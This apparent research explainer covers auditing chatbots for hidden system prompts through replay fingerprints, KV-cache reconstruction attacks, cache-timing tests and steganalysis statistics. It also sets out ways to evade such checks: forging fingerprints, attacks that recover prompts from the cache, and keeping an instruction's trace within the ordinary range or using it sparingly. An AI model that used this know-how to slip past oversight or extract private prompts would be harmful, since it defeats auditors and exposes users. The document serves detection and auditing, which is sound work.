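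The number of mismatches doesn't identify the cause either. When Ong and colleagues replayed a conversation with the wrong model, they got at least 125 exponent mismatches out of 128. Conversations with the supplement prompt gave at least 95, but some may have given many more, so the two ranges may overlap.

A match doesn't rule out hidden instructions either. The provider may have edited the declared prompt too slightly for the change to be detected. It could also have generated the reply with a hidden prompt and then forged the fingerprints by running the declared prompt over that reply, unless a safeguard such as hardware attestation prevents this. And if the instruction is in the weights, the replay will match because it uses the same weights.

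An auditor who finds a mismatch can look for its cause by replaying the conversation with other inputs. If an older template brings the mismatches down to the normal range, the template is a likely explanation. If adding a suspected instruction does so, that is good evidence that the model received this instruction or something very close to it. The auditor can't be sure of the exact wording, because TOPLOC is weak at detecting small edits and several similar prompts might pass. If the auditor has no candidate to try, the mismatch reveals almost nothing about the content of the hidden text.

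## Can the key-value cache alone give it away?

An auditor who has the whole key-value cache can find hidden text without a replay or a declared prompt. But a provider might hand over only the entries for the visible text, or only statistics on how its servers used the cache, and either would support much weaker conclusions.

### Counting the entries

The model adds one entry per layer to the cache for every token it processes, so the auditor can start by counting entries. Suppose a provider declares no system prompt, and a conversation with the supplement chatbot consists of a 24-token question and a 180-token reply, with 15 more tokens from the chat template. The last token of the reply has no entry yet, because the model computes a token's keys and values only when it processes that token to predict the next one. If there is no system prompt, the cache should therefore hold 218 entries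 at each layer.

| | Entries per layer |
|---|---|
| User's question | 24 |
| Reply, without its last token | 179 |
| Chat template | 15 |
| Expected total | 218 |
| Total in the cache | 328 |
| Unexplained | 110 |

The 84-word supplement prompt would account for roughly that many extra entries. Counting entries doesn't require the model's weights, and it works just as well when the conversation has nothing to do with supplements, such as one about tax returns. The count also includes an instruction that the provider stored as optimised vectors, since each vector takes up an entry.

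Serving software such as vLLM stores the cache in blocks, which hold 16 tokens each by default, and the auditor may learn only how many blocks a conversation occupies. The expected 218 entries need 14 blocks and the actual 328 need 21, so the auditor can infer that the hidden text is 103 to 118 tokens long. The taco prompt is about five tokens long and would fit in the empty space in the fourteenth block, so the auditor would miss it.

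A surplus of cache entries doesn't always come from an instruction. Some models write out reasoning that the provider removes before showing the reply, and *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) demonstrates that this discarded reasoning can still influence the output through entries left in the cache. The auditor would need to count that text too. Some servers also drop entries to save memory. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) compares five schemes for doing this, with limits of 32 to 384 entries for a 512-token context, and under any of them a hidden prompt might produce no surplus. The count also stays the same if the provider replaces one company's name in the declared prompt with another of the same length.

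### Reading the hidden tokens

*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) introduces three ways to reconstruct text from a cache. The paper describes them as attacks on users' privacy, but an auditor could also apply them to a hidden prompt.

Inversion undoes the first layer's multiplication. An auditor with the weights, which include the value matrix W, can work back from a token's stored value *v* to its rescaled vector *x*:

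x = v (Wᵀ)⁻¹

For a key, the auditor first undoes the rotation that encodes the token's position. No other token has affected *x* at this point, so the auditor can identify the token directly from *x*.

The formula requires a square matrix that has an inverse. Older models such as LLaMA-7B meet this condition, but most recent ones use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key and one value to save memory. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reduces each vector of 4,096 numbers to a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each, and many different vectors give the same result. Suppose a token's vector is (3, 2). If the model stores the sum and the difference of the two numbers, 5 and 1, only (3, 2) fits. If it stores only the sum, (4, 1) and (0, 5) fit as well.

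An auditor can get around this because a model has a fixed vocabulary, often of around 100,000 tokens. If the only tokens in the example are (3, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 6), a sum of 5 must mean (3, 2). In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compute the first-layer value of every token in the vocabulary and look for the closest match to each stored value. The computed values can be reused for every conversation, and the method works on models with grouped-query attention. With an unprotected cache, an auditor could look up the hidden entries in order and read the system prompt. Yi and colleagues caution that the method may not suit architectures that add position information to a token's vector at the start.

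In later layers, a token's entry also depends on the text before it, so a fixed table no longer works. The collision method of Luo and colleagues recovers the text one token at a time instead:

next token = the candidate *t* that minimises distance(stored key, key computed for *t* after the tokens already recovered)

Suppose the auditor has recovered "Whenever a user" from the supplement prompt. The auditor runs the model on that text followed by each candidate for the next token, such as "asks" or "wants", and compares the resulting key with the stored one. The correct token's key should be much closer than the others. To save time, Luo and colleagues test the candidates in batches of 256, starting with those to which the model assigns the highest probability, and stop when one key's distance is more than three standard deviations below the batch average. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, testing only the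 most likely eighth of the vocabulary cut the average time per layer from 5.06 to 2.17 seconds and kept 96.1% of the accuracy.

A single mistake is serious because it changes the context for every later token. If the correct token is the 64th candidate, the three-standard-deviation rule accepts an earlier, wrong candidate about 8% of the time. Luo and colleagues reduced these errors by feeding the model known text and using the resulting distances to set a better threshold.

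The researchers tested the methods on 1,000 real chatbot conversations and scored the reconstructions with BERTScore, which compares meaning. A perfect match scores 1, and they treat anything below about 0.1 as no better than chance.

| Model | Inversion, first layer | Collision, middle layer | Calibrated collision, middle layer | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 | 0.765 |
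| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.544 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.071 | 0.652 | 1.000 | 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.229 | 0.552 | 0.983 | 0.422 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, using the original weights | 0.083 | 0.492 | 0.258 | 0.610 |

LLaMA-3.2-1B is an exception to the rule about grouped-query attention. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the high rank of its matrix relative to the size of its vectors. Calibrated collision still reached 0.894 on this model's first layer but did badly on its middle layers. In the bottom row, the auditor has nearly the right weights. The team used LLaMA-7B's weights on a cache from LLaMA-2-7B, and every method failed.

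The experiments didn't test system prompts separately, but a system prompt should be no harder to recover than a user's message. It may be easier, because collision has to start at the first token, which is where the system prompt begins. An auditor with the right weights should be able to recover nearly all of the system prompt from the entries of any single layer alone.

The last column of the table gives the results of a simpler method, in which Luo and colleagues loaded the cache into the model and added the instruction "Repeat the previous content". The answers often captured the general meaning but lost much of the wording. As with questioning a chatbot, the model might refuse if the hidden prompt includes instructions to keep it secret.

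None of these methods would produce a sentence from optimised vectors, because those vectors don't correspond to tokens. The auditor would probably find that even the closest token was a poor match, which would be good evidence that someone had put something other than text into the cache. But the auditor still wouldn't know what the vectors made the model do.

### Scrambling the cache

A provider can also scramble the cache before storing it. Luo and colleagues designed a defence called KV-Cloak to protect users from whoever operates the storage, and it would hinder an auditor too. It treats the keys in each block as the rows of a matrix K, and stores

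K′ = S P (K + A) M

S and M are secret matrices. P shuffles the rows in a new random order for every block. A adds a marker with unusually large numbers, which lets the server remove the marker without keeping a record of the order. The server doesn't need to restore the original order, because the keys already encode their positions and attention adds up the values.

KV-Cloak reduced every reconstruction score to below 0.1 and had almost no effect on the model's accuracy. In an unoptimised test, it added 15 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, compared with about 3,000 for standard AES encryption.

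Yi and colleagues later broke KV-Cloak. It shuffles each block of 16 tokens into one of about 21 trillion possible orders, to make guessing the order infeasible. But if a prompt repeats a single token, all 16 first-layer values are identical and shuffling them has no effect. Only the marker moves, so the block has 16 possible states, and comparing those states reveals the secret matrices. A prompt of 2,048 tokens was enough in all 100 trials. Yi and colleagues then recovered every token in the protected blocks of 3,000 real user prompts, though not the order of the tokens within each block. A language model could usually put them into an order close to the original. When the researchers changed the secrets, their old calibration recovered only 0.412% of tokens, but a new calibration recovered 100%. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the vulnerability.

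The attack only works if the probe and the target share the same secrets. An auditor could use one conversation as both, filling the user's message with the repeated token while the hidden prompt already occupies the blocks before it. If providers replaced the shuffling with authenticated encryption, as Yi and colleagues recommend, an auditor would need the provider's key.

### When only the visible entries remain

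A provider could delete the hidden prompt's entries before handing over the cache, leaving only those for visible tokens. From the second layer on, the remaining entries still carry a trace of the prompt, which may or may not contain anything specific.

In *KV-Repurpose*, Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) report evidence that the key-value cache alone can give away a hidden prompt. While building software that saves a document's cache entries and reuses them after a different opening, they noticed that information from the old opening sometimes reappeared. To test this, they put "My name is" and one of 100 common American or Japanese surnames before a document, kept only the document's entries, and reused them in a new conversation that asked for the name. For 35 of the names, the model answered correctly in at least one of three attempts. When they built the cache without a name in front,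 no names leaked.

The control makes a lucky guess an unlikely explanation. But the set-up also made a leak more likely, because the saved segment included a request to say the name, which probably led the model to store information about the name in the entries for that request. A user's question about tiredness is much less likely to make the model copy the wording of the supplement prompt into later entries. An auditor who can write the first message could try to make a leak more likely by asking the model to recall its instructions, then examine the entries for that message. Nobody seems to have tried this with a system prompt.

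Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HijackKV*, showed that these entries can also influence what the model does. They optimised a piece of text so that placing it before an ordinary passage changed the passage's saved entries, which then pushed later answers towards a chosen falsehood. The method succeeded on the first attempt 94% of the time on average, even though the later conversations didn't contain the optimised text. An ordinary system prompt isn't optimised this way, so its influence may be much weaker.

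Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a passage's entries changed when different openings preceded it. The keys differed by about 50% and the values by about 25% from those for the passage on its own. Part of the difference in the keys may come from the shift in position. An auditor can measure such differences only by running a replay to compute what the entries should have been.

Without a replay, the auditor might have to rely on summary statistics such as the norm, which is the length of a key or value vector. Norms discard a lot of information. In the earlier two-token example, the hidden prompt moved the attention output from (2, 1) to (1.8, 1.2). That shift is 13% of the original length, but the length itself fell by only 3%. Differences in subject or language may well change the average norm by more than that.

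Attention weights look more promising. A token's attention weights add up to one, so if those on the visible text and the template add up to only 0.95, the remaining 0.05 went to something undeclared. The provider would have to record the weights during the original conversation, because weights recalculated from the visible entries alone would always add up to one.

No published work appears to test either statistic on hidden prompts. Researchers who audit caches from outside have mostly studied whether providers reuse one customer's cache entries for another.

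### Cached tokens and shared blocks

Providers reuse cache entries when a new request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one. *Mirage* (2026) explains that the match must start at the first token because each entry depends on everything before it. System prompts come first and often stay the same, so they account for much of this reuse.

Some providers report how many input tokens they read from the cache in a field called cached_tokens. *CacheProbe* (2026) uses this field to audit caching and counts a result as positive if more than half of the test requests have cached tokens amounting to over 90% of the expected prefix. An auditor could adapt this to hidden prompts by sending a string of random letters that nobody has sent before. The server can't have cached that string, so any cached tokens it reports must belong to text before the string. The auditor would still have to subtract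 the tokens in the template and any declared prompt, and trust the provider to include hidden tokens in the figure.

Server logs offer similar evidence. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, studied records from Alibaba's cloud, including one set of requests from customers' programs. Fewer than one request in a thousand in that set continued an earlier conversation, so single-turn requests produced 97% of the cache reuse. An unlimited cache could have supplied 54% of all the blocks, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to system prompts that customers write into their programs and send with every request.

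They reached this conclusion without reading any of the text. Alibaba had replaced each block of four tokens with a number produced by a salted hash, which always gives the same number for the same tokens but doesn't reveal them. If thousands of requests begin with the same 28 numbers, they share at least their first 112 tokens. An auditor who doesn't know the salt can't check a suspected prompt by hashing it.

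The researchers could also estimate the length of the system prompts. Storing only the first half of each request gave almost as much reuse as storing all of it, so they suspect that most of the system prompts took up less than half of the request, though they couldn't check this against the text.

Reuse between different customers was rare in these records. If a provider secretly put the same prompt before everyone's requests, unrelated customers' requests would begin with the same blocks, which would stand out in a log like this one. An ordinary template or default prompt would produce the same pattern, though, so the auditor would need to know how long those are.

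### Response times

Reuse also makes the first word of a reply arrive sooner, and customers can measure this without the provider's help. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, sent providers prompts of 5,000 random letters, then prompts with the same first 95%. They compared the response times with those for entirely new prompts, using 250 measurements of each. They counted a provider as caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. In September and October 2024 they detected caching at eight of 17 providers, and seven of those eight shared a cache between customers. At least five providers made changes after hearing about the results.

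Timing tests can miss caching that a provider openly reports. DeepSeek's responses included the number of cached tokens, but Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in its response times.

The test is also poorly suited to hidden prompts. Gu and colleagues ignore the default system prompt and formatting that many services add to each request, because these tokens are few and constant in number. A hidden prompt would delay new and repeated prompts equally, so comparing them would not reveal it. The auditor could compare the service with a copy of the model that has no hidden prompt, but differences in hardware and traffic could easily affect the timing more than 110 extra tokens would. If the server had already cached the hidden prompt, most of this extra delay would disappear.

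An auditor can't learn a hidden prompt's content directly from timing, because a prompt about vitamins takes as long to process as one of the same length about homelessness. The auditor would have to guess the hidden text and check whether the guess produced a fast response. In an ordinary chat, the guess would come after the real hidden prompt, so it could never match it from the first token. The check could work only if the auditor could send text without the provider's additions to a server that used the same cache.

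Even then, the guess would have to be nearly perfect. Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts one token at a time but couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token. Each attempt also added the guess to the cache, which spoiled later measurements. With blocks of 16 tokens, processing speeds up only if the auditor guesses a whole block correctly, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁸⁰ possible blocks. An auditor who already has a suspected prompt would need only one guess, but the supplement prompt is probably too short for a correct guess to produce a detectable speedup. Detection from timing was fairly steady for prompts above about 1,000 tokens and fell to chance as prompts became shorter.

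A slow response wouldn't rule out the suspected prompt either, since a busy server may already have deleted the matching entries. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) reports that, in tests with realistic traffic, such deletions caused misses in 2% to 11% of trials when the cache was about half full, and in 26% to 32% when it was 94% full. A provider could also remove this timing signal by delaying cached responses until they took as long as uncached ones.

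## How much evidence does a detector need?

Response times, cache statistics and activations vary even between clean conversations, so an auditor has to decide when a measurement is unusual enough to suggest a hidden instruction. Statisticians treat this as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor chooses between two explanations for the same measurements, one with a hidden instruction and one without.

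*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) applies hypothesis testing to steganography, the practice of hiding a message so that nobody notices there is one. In the usual illustration, a warden who knows what two prisoners' ordinary letters to each other look like has to decide whether a given letter also contains an escape plan. An auditor looking for a hidden system prompt has much the same task, but examines activations instead of letters.

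### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a detector gives each conversation a low, medium or high score, and the auditor knows how often each score occurs:

| Score | Without a hidden instruction | With one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Medium | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| High | 5% | 50% | 10 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a score when the instruction is present divided by the probability of the same score when it is absent. A high score is ten times as likely when the instruction is present, while a medium score is about equally likely either way and so provides almost no evidence.

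According to the Neyman–Pearson theorem, the best rule is to flag every conversation whose likelihood ratio is above some threshold. No other rule with the same false-positive rate catches more instructed conversations. Flagging only the high scores catches 50% of the instructed conversations, with a false-positive rate of 5%. An auditor who instead flagged one medium score in five would have the same false-positive rate but catch only 6% of the instructed conversations.

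Relative entropy measures how much evidence a conversation provides on average:

D(hidden ‖ ordinary) = sum over all scores of P_hidden × ln(P_hidden ÷ P_ordinary)

The relative entropy D(hidden ‖ ordinary) is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the instruction is present. It is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Relative entropy is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order. In the example, D(hidden ‖ ordinary) is 0.96 nats and D(ordinary ‖ hidden) is 0.72 nats.

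Cachin used D(ordinary ‖ hidden) to define the security of a steganographic system. The system is ε-secure if this relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero, so that the warden learns nothing from reading the letters. A warden who never makes a false accusation misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^−ε, where ε is in bits, so with one bit of relative entropy the warden would miss at least half of the hidden messages.

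### From error rates to nats

Every detector reduces its measurements to a flag or a pass. This reduction can't increase the relative entropy, a result known as the data-processing inequality. In the example, merging the low and medium scores into a single "pass" lowers the relative entropy from 0.96 to 0.83 nats.

The flags therefore can't contain more evidence than the activations did. For a detector with true-positive rate T and false-positive rate F, this gives

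D(hidden ‖ ordinary) ≥ T ln(T/F) + (1 − T) ln((1 − T)/(1 − F))

Suppose the auditor wants to catch 90% of instructed cases with a false-positive rate of 1%. The bound then requires 0.9 × ln 90 + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99), or about 3.82 nats, of evidence. If the activations provide less than that, no detector can reach both rates, however much computing power or training data it has. Cachin's version of the bound, which takes the distributions in the other order, requires 2.22 nats.

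The inequality also works in reverse. Khoury, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) used it in *Maude-HCS* to audit systems that disguise secret messages as ordinary network traffic. They measured a detector's two error rates and calculated the minimum difference between traffic with and without secret messages. The detector in the first section's example, with rates of 90% and 5%, would imply a difference of at least 2.4 nats. Using the least favourable rates within the sampling error, as Khoury and colleagues do, would lower this minimum to below 2. A weak detector can't show that the difference is small, because someone else might build a better one.

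### Pooling conversations

One conversation may provide far less than 3.82 nats of evidence. Ker (2007) similarly argued that a single image usually contains too little evidence for error rates as low as one in 100,000. A warden can address this by pooling, or combining the scores of many images into one decision, and an auditor can do the same with conversations.

Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a hidden instruction raises the average by 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration. The relative entropy, D, is half the square of that shift, so each conversation provides 0.02 nats of evidence. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard inequality under which the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most √(D/2), which is only ten percentage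 points here.

Relative entropy adds up across independent conversations. The auditor therefore needs at least 3.82 ÷ 0.02 conversations, which rounds up to 192. This is a lower limit, and even the best test needs more. For bell curves of equal width, the best test adds up the scores. The sum of *n* scores has a standard deviation of √n, and the instruction raises it by 0.2n, which is 0.2√n standard deviations. A false-positive rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the ordinary average, and a true-positive rate of 90% requires the instructed average to be another 1.28 above that:

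0.2√n ≥ 2.33 + 1.28, so n ≥ 326

| Conversations | True-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% |
| 25 | 9% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 192 | 67% |
| 326 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99.997% |

For a fixed false-positive rate, the miss rate eventually shrinks exponentially as the auditor collects more data, and the relative entropy determines how fast. This result is Stein's lemma, which Cachin also uses.

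Adding up the scores isn't always best. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) describes a common type of detector that checks each image separately and flags the whole batch if any image triggers it. The table below compares this method with adding up the scores on 326 conversations, with a false-positive rate of 1% for the whole batch. It covers instructions that shift every score slightly and instructions that, like the supplement prompt, have a large effect on a few conversations.

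| Effect of the instruction | Adding up the scores | Flagging the batch for one extreme score |
|---|---|---|
| Every score rises by 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| One score in 100 rises by 6 | 14% | 96% |

An auditor who doesn't know what kind of instruction to expect could run both tests and allow each half of the false alarms.

Pooling also depends on the conversations being independent. Conversations with the same provider share its software, hardware and chat template, any of which could shift all the scores together. Pooling more of these conversations averages out the random variation specific to each one, but not the variation they share. Even if the correlation between any two scores is only 0.01, the true-positive rate in the example can't exceed about 37%, however many conversations the auditor collects.

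Background information can help more than extra conversations. Cachin's model allows outside events such as the weather to influence ordinary letters, provided that everyone, including the warden, knows about them. An auditor can treat the visible text as this kind of shared information. If the subject of a conversation explains three-quarters of the variance in the scores, comparing health conversations only with other health conversations halves the standard deviation. The shift then grows from 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, and the auditor needs 82 conversations instead of 326. Replay reduces the variation most, because comparing two runs on identical text removes nearly everything except rounding.

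### When hidden instructions are rare

If a detector flags 90% of conversations that contain a hidden instruction and 1% of those that don't, most of its flags can still be wrong. If an auditor checks 10,000 conversations and 1% contain a hidden instruction, the detector flags 90 of the 100 conversations with an instruction and 99 of the 9,900 without one. Only 90 of the 189 flags, or about 48%, are correct.

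The same calculation works with odds. The odds of a hidden instruction start at 1 to 99. A flag is 90 times as likely in an instructed conversation as in a clean one, so it raises the odds to 90 to 99. Weaker evidence raises the odds much less. In an example from Khoury and colleagues, one nat of evidence raises an observer's suspicion of hidden traffic from 1% to only about 2.7%.

If only one conversation in 1,000 contained a hidden instruction, about 8% of the flags would be correct. In the original example, a second flag from an independent test would raise the share from 48% to nearly 99%. But rerunning the same detector on similar conversations may repeat the mistake. For example, if an unusual chat template caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause another.

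The auditor also has to decide whether to count conversations or providers. A provider that uses a hidden prompt may well put it before every conversation. In that case, the starting probability should be the share of providers that use hidden prompts, and the auditor needs error rates for judging whole providers, not single conversations. Nobody appears to know how common hidden prompts are, so any starting probability is partly a guess.

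### Why an effective instruction must change the activations

A language model calculates its next-token probabilities from the final token's last-layer activation, using fixed weights. An auditor therefore knows, without taking any measurements, that two runs with the same activation there must give the same probabilities.

Suppose a user asks how to feel less tired, and the reply so far is "You could try". The supplement prompt raises the probability that the next token is "Jack's" from almost zero to 20%. The model computes this probability from its last-layer activation, so the activation must differ between the two runs even though the visible text is the same. The same is true of any hidden prompt that changes what the model is likely to write next. The provider can avoid this only by changing the reply outside the model, for example with a filter that edits it afterwards.

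The data-processing inequality applies here too, since the model computes its output from its activations. With ideal detectors, an auditor who has both the activations and the text does at least as well as one who has only the text. Real detectors learn from limited data, so an auditor who has both can do worse.

An instruction can change the activations without changing the answer, as most of the one-word persona changes did in Poonia and Jain's experiment. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always lead to different last-token activations, and that training preserves this property. But the proof doesn't put a useful minimum on the size of the difference, and a very small one could disappear in rounding.

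The argument also compares activations from two runs, one with a hidden prompt and one without. The auditor may have only one run, in which case they can't see the change. The proof applies equally to harmless prompts, so a reminder of today's date or an instruction to answer in French would also change the activations.

### What counts as ordinary?

The null hypothesis is the explanation the auditor accepts unless the evidence against it is strong. In a replay, the null hypothesis is that the model received no other prompt. The auditor knows what the activations should be if this is true, apart from rounding, and TOPLOC's thresholds test this hypothesis. One conversation can be enough to reject it, though the cause may be harmless, such as an undeclared date in the prompt.

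An auditor without a full declared prompt usually has to use the null hypothesis that the model received some ordinary prompt. Otherwise, every harmless system prompt would count as suspicious. The distribution under this hypothesis is much wider than the one for a single declared prompt, because it has to cover all the personas, tool descriptions and style rules that providers commonly use.

Suppose a score measures how far the activations are from those of a run without any system prompt, and rounding error gives it a standard deviation of 1. The supplement prompt raises the score by 20. If the null hypothesis is "no other prompt", the result is 20 standard deviations from the expected score, which is strong evidence of another prompt. If the null hypothesis is instead "an ordinary system prompt", and such prompts raise the score by 18 on average with a standard deviation of 10, the same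 result is only 0.2 standard deviations above average.

That is the same shift as in the pooling example, but here 326 conversations wouldn't be enough. The provider uses one system prompt for all of them, so the auditor has sampled only one prompt. Averaging removes the rounding noise but can't show whether this prompt is unusual. If the scores of ordinary prompts follow a bell curve, a false-positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 41. The supplement prompt's average score would stay near 20 even after a million conversations, so the auditor would never flag it. The auditor needs a score that responds to what the instruction makes the model do, or a comparison that holds the ordinary prompt fixed, such as the same service before and after a suspected change.

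Cachin recognised that his definition depends heavily on what counts as ordinary. If prisoners normally sent each other strings of random bits, they could send encrypted messages that looked exactly the same, and the system would be perfectly secure. But, as he points out, no warden would let prisoners send random bits. An auditor could similarly count too many kinds of prompt as ordinary. If the list includes prompts that promote the provider's own products, the supplement prompt may look ordinary too.

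The alternative hypothesis can also be too vague. The Neyman–Pearson theorem identifies the best test only when the auditor can specify both distributions. "The model received the supplement prompt" is specific enough, but "the model received some hidden instruction" covers many possible instructions, and a test that works well for one may be nearly useless for another.

### The square-root law

Steganography researchers have studied the closely related question of how much a sender can hide as the amount of ordinary material grows. Under the square-root law, the amount a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the available space. El-Arsh and colleagues give the example that an image four times as large can hold only twice as many hidden bits at the same risk of detection.

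The reason is the same squared shift as in the pooling example. Suppose a sender spreads *m* changes at random over *n* pixels. The distribution of each pixel shifts in proportion to m/n, so its relative entropy grows with (m/n)². Over *n* pixels, the total is proportional to m²/n, which stays constant if *m* grows in proportion to √n. Ker (2010) states in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* that a detector can become arbitrarily accurate if m/√n grows without bound, but that every detector eventually does little better than guessing if m/√n shrinks to zero.

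The basic proof assumes that the pixels are independent, that the message changes them independently, and that these changes alter the pixels' distribution. It also assumes that the warden knows exactly what ordinary images look like. Filler, Ker and Fridrich extended the proof to images in which each pixel depends on the one before in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009). Ker found a similar law for wardens with imperfect knowledge in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010). In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), experiments with real images and four detection methods closely matched the law.

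Researchers disagree about how widely the law applies. El-Arsh and colleagues say it holds for any method of hiding or detection. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, recommend taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because some systems can hide an amount proportional to the space. These systems reproduce the ordinary distribution exactly, so the relative entropy is zero and a larger sample gives the warden no more evidence. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes one for sources in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

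The mathematics on the two sides is compatible, and Che and colleagues trace the disagreement to what counts as a realistic system. Filler and colleagues think perfect systems are unlikely for complex material such as photographs, because nobody knows its exact distribution. The claim by El-Arsh and colleagues is therefore too broad, but the law is a reasonable guide for senders who can't imitate ordinary material perfectly.

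The square root law's exact capacity figures don't apply to a hidden system prompt, because nobody has to decode the prompt from the activations and the provider doesn't choose which numbers to change. But the squared relationship still applies, so if the trace in each conversation is half as large, the auditor needs four times as many conversations. An auditor who knows the ordinary distribution will eventually catch a provider that leaves the same small trace in every independent conversation. To keep the risk of detection constant as traffic grows, the provider could use the instruction in only some conversations. If each trace is small and the auditor doesn't know which conversations contain the instruction, a hundred times as much traffic would allow only ten times as many conversations with it.

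This advantage depends on the auditor knowing what the model's internal state looks like under ordinary system prompts. Che and colleagues studied a sender who hides messages in the noise of a communication channel. When everyone knew the noise level exactly, the amount of information the sender could safely hide followed the square-root law. When they knew only a range for the noise level, that amount could grow in direct proportion to the number of transmissions, because the eavesdropper couldn't tell a message from slightly noisier conditions. Similarly, an auditor can't tell a hidden instruction from an ordinary system prompt if its effect falls within the ordinary range.

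## Which features should a detector measure?

Activations mostly reflect the visible text, so a detector has to find a weak signal underneath a strong one. Researchers in steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages, have long had the same problem with photographs. A message may change some pixels by one brightness level out of 256, while the picture itself ranges from black to white. Much of the field's progress came from better features, the numbers a classifier takes as input.

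### Removing the picture

Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010), in *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix*, designed features to detect LSB matching, a method of hiding messages in images. A greyscale image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the last binary digit of a pixel doesn't match the next bit of the message, the sender adds or subtracts 1 at random so that it does. A message of 0.5 bits per pixel changes about a quarter of the pixels, each by too little for anyone to see.

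The noise in a camera sensor's raw output is largely independent from pixel to pixel, but the camera then interpolates colours and filters the image, which makes the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated. The sender's random changes disturb that correlation, so they can be detected.

To expose them, Pevný and colleagues remove most of the picture by subtracting from each pixel the one to its right. Here are four pixels from a patch of sky:

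| | Pixels | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 120, 122, 123, 123 | −2, −1, 0 |
| With a message | 120, 123, 122, 123 | −3, 1, −1 |

A change of 1 is small compared with a pixel brightness of 120, but it is as large as some of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Subtracting a neighbour's brightness from a pixel's amounts to predicting that the two will be equal and measuring the error. Steganalysts call this error a residual, which is unrelated to a model's residual stream.

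Subtracting neighbouring pixels also reduces the number of cases to count, from 65,536 pairs of values to 511 differences. In about 10,700 images, the difference hardly depended on how bright the pixels were, so ignoring brightness loses little information. Pevný and colleagues then kept only differences from −3 to 3, because larger ones are too rare to estimate well in a small image.

The features record how often each difference follows each combination of the previous two. Each difference can take seven values, so there are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 cases. The researchers average the horizontal and vertical results into one set of 343 and the diagonal results into another, which makes 686 features. They call these features SPAM, for subtractive pixel adjacency model.

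Using more neighbours helped more than allowing larger differences. When the features used only one previous difference, a set of 162 covering differences from −4 to 4 worked better than a set of 578 covering −8 to 8. The 686-feature set was the most accurate on all four image collections, and the next-best method had about three times its error.

### From 686 features to 34,671

In 2012, Jessica Fridrich and Jan Kodovský published the spatial rich model, which combines many ways of predicting a pixel. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, describe how it works. It has 45 predictors. Some estimate a pixel from a weighted sum of its neighbours, and others take the smallest or largest of up to five simpler residuals. The model then quantizes and truncates each residual:

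r = the whole number nearest to (residual ÷ q), limited to the range −T to T

With q = 2 and T = 2, a residual of −2 becomes −1. A residual of 8 becomes 4, which the limit cuts to 2.

Next, the model counts how often each combination of values appears in four adjacent pixels (co-occurrences). Five possible values give 5⁴ = 625 combinations. *Recasting Residual-based Local Descriptors as Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), which applies the method to forged images, uses three values and so has only 81 combinations. The rich model repeats the count with different predictors and step sizes. Fridrich's group at Binghamton University lists 34,671 features from 106 submodels in DDE Lab's *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* (2011), or 12,753 if the step size is fixed.

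A single classifier with this many inputs is slow to train and can easily fit chance patterns in its training data. Steganalysts therefore use an ensemble, in which many simple linear classifiers each learn from a random selection of the features and then vote. Each classifier finds the weighted sum of its features that best separates clean images from altered ones, relative to the spread within each group.

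Even so, some hiding methods remain hard to detect. One of them, WOW, puts its changes in textured areas, where prediction errors are already large. *Steganalysis via a Convolutional Neural Network using Large Convolution Filters* (2016) reports that rich models have an error rate against WOW of 0.18 at 0.4 bits per pixel and 0.34 at 0.1. Error rates in this field are usually the average of the false-positive rate and the share of messages missed, so guessing gives 0.5. At 0.1 bits per pixel, a 512 by 512 pixel image holds a message of more than three kilobytes.

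Those figures already include a correction for which pixels the sender probably changed. Denemark, Sedighi and colleagues (2014) found that even imprecise information about which pixels were likely changed can improve detection substantially (*Selection-channel-aware rich model for Steganalysis of digital images*).

### The same steps on activations

No published work appears to use these feature sets on a language model's activations, so this use is untested. The closest work, *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026), cites the rich models but uses linear probes to detect fine-tuning that taught a model to leak data covertly. Liu and colleagues applied the features to a new problem, detecting adversarial images, which contain small changes that make an image classifier give the wrong answer. They report accurate detection, but their method still measures changes to pixels.

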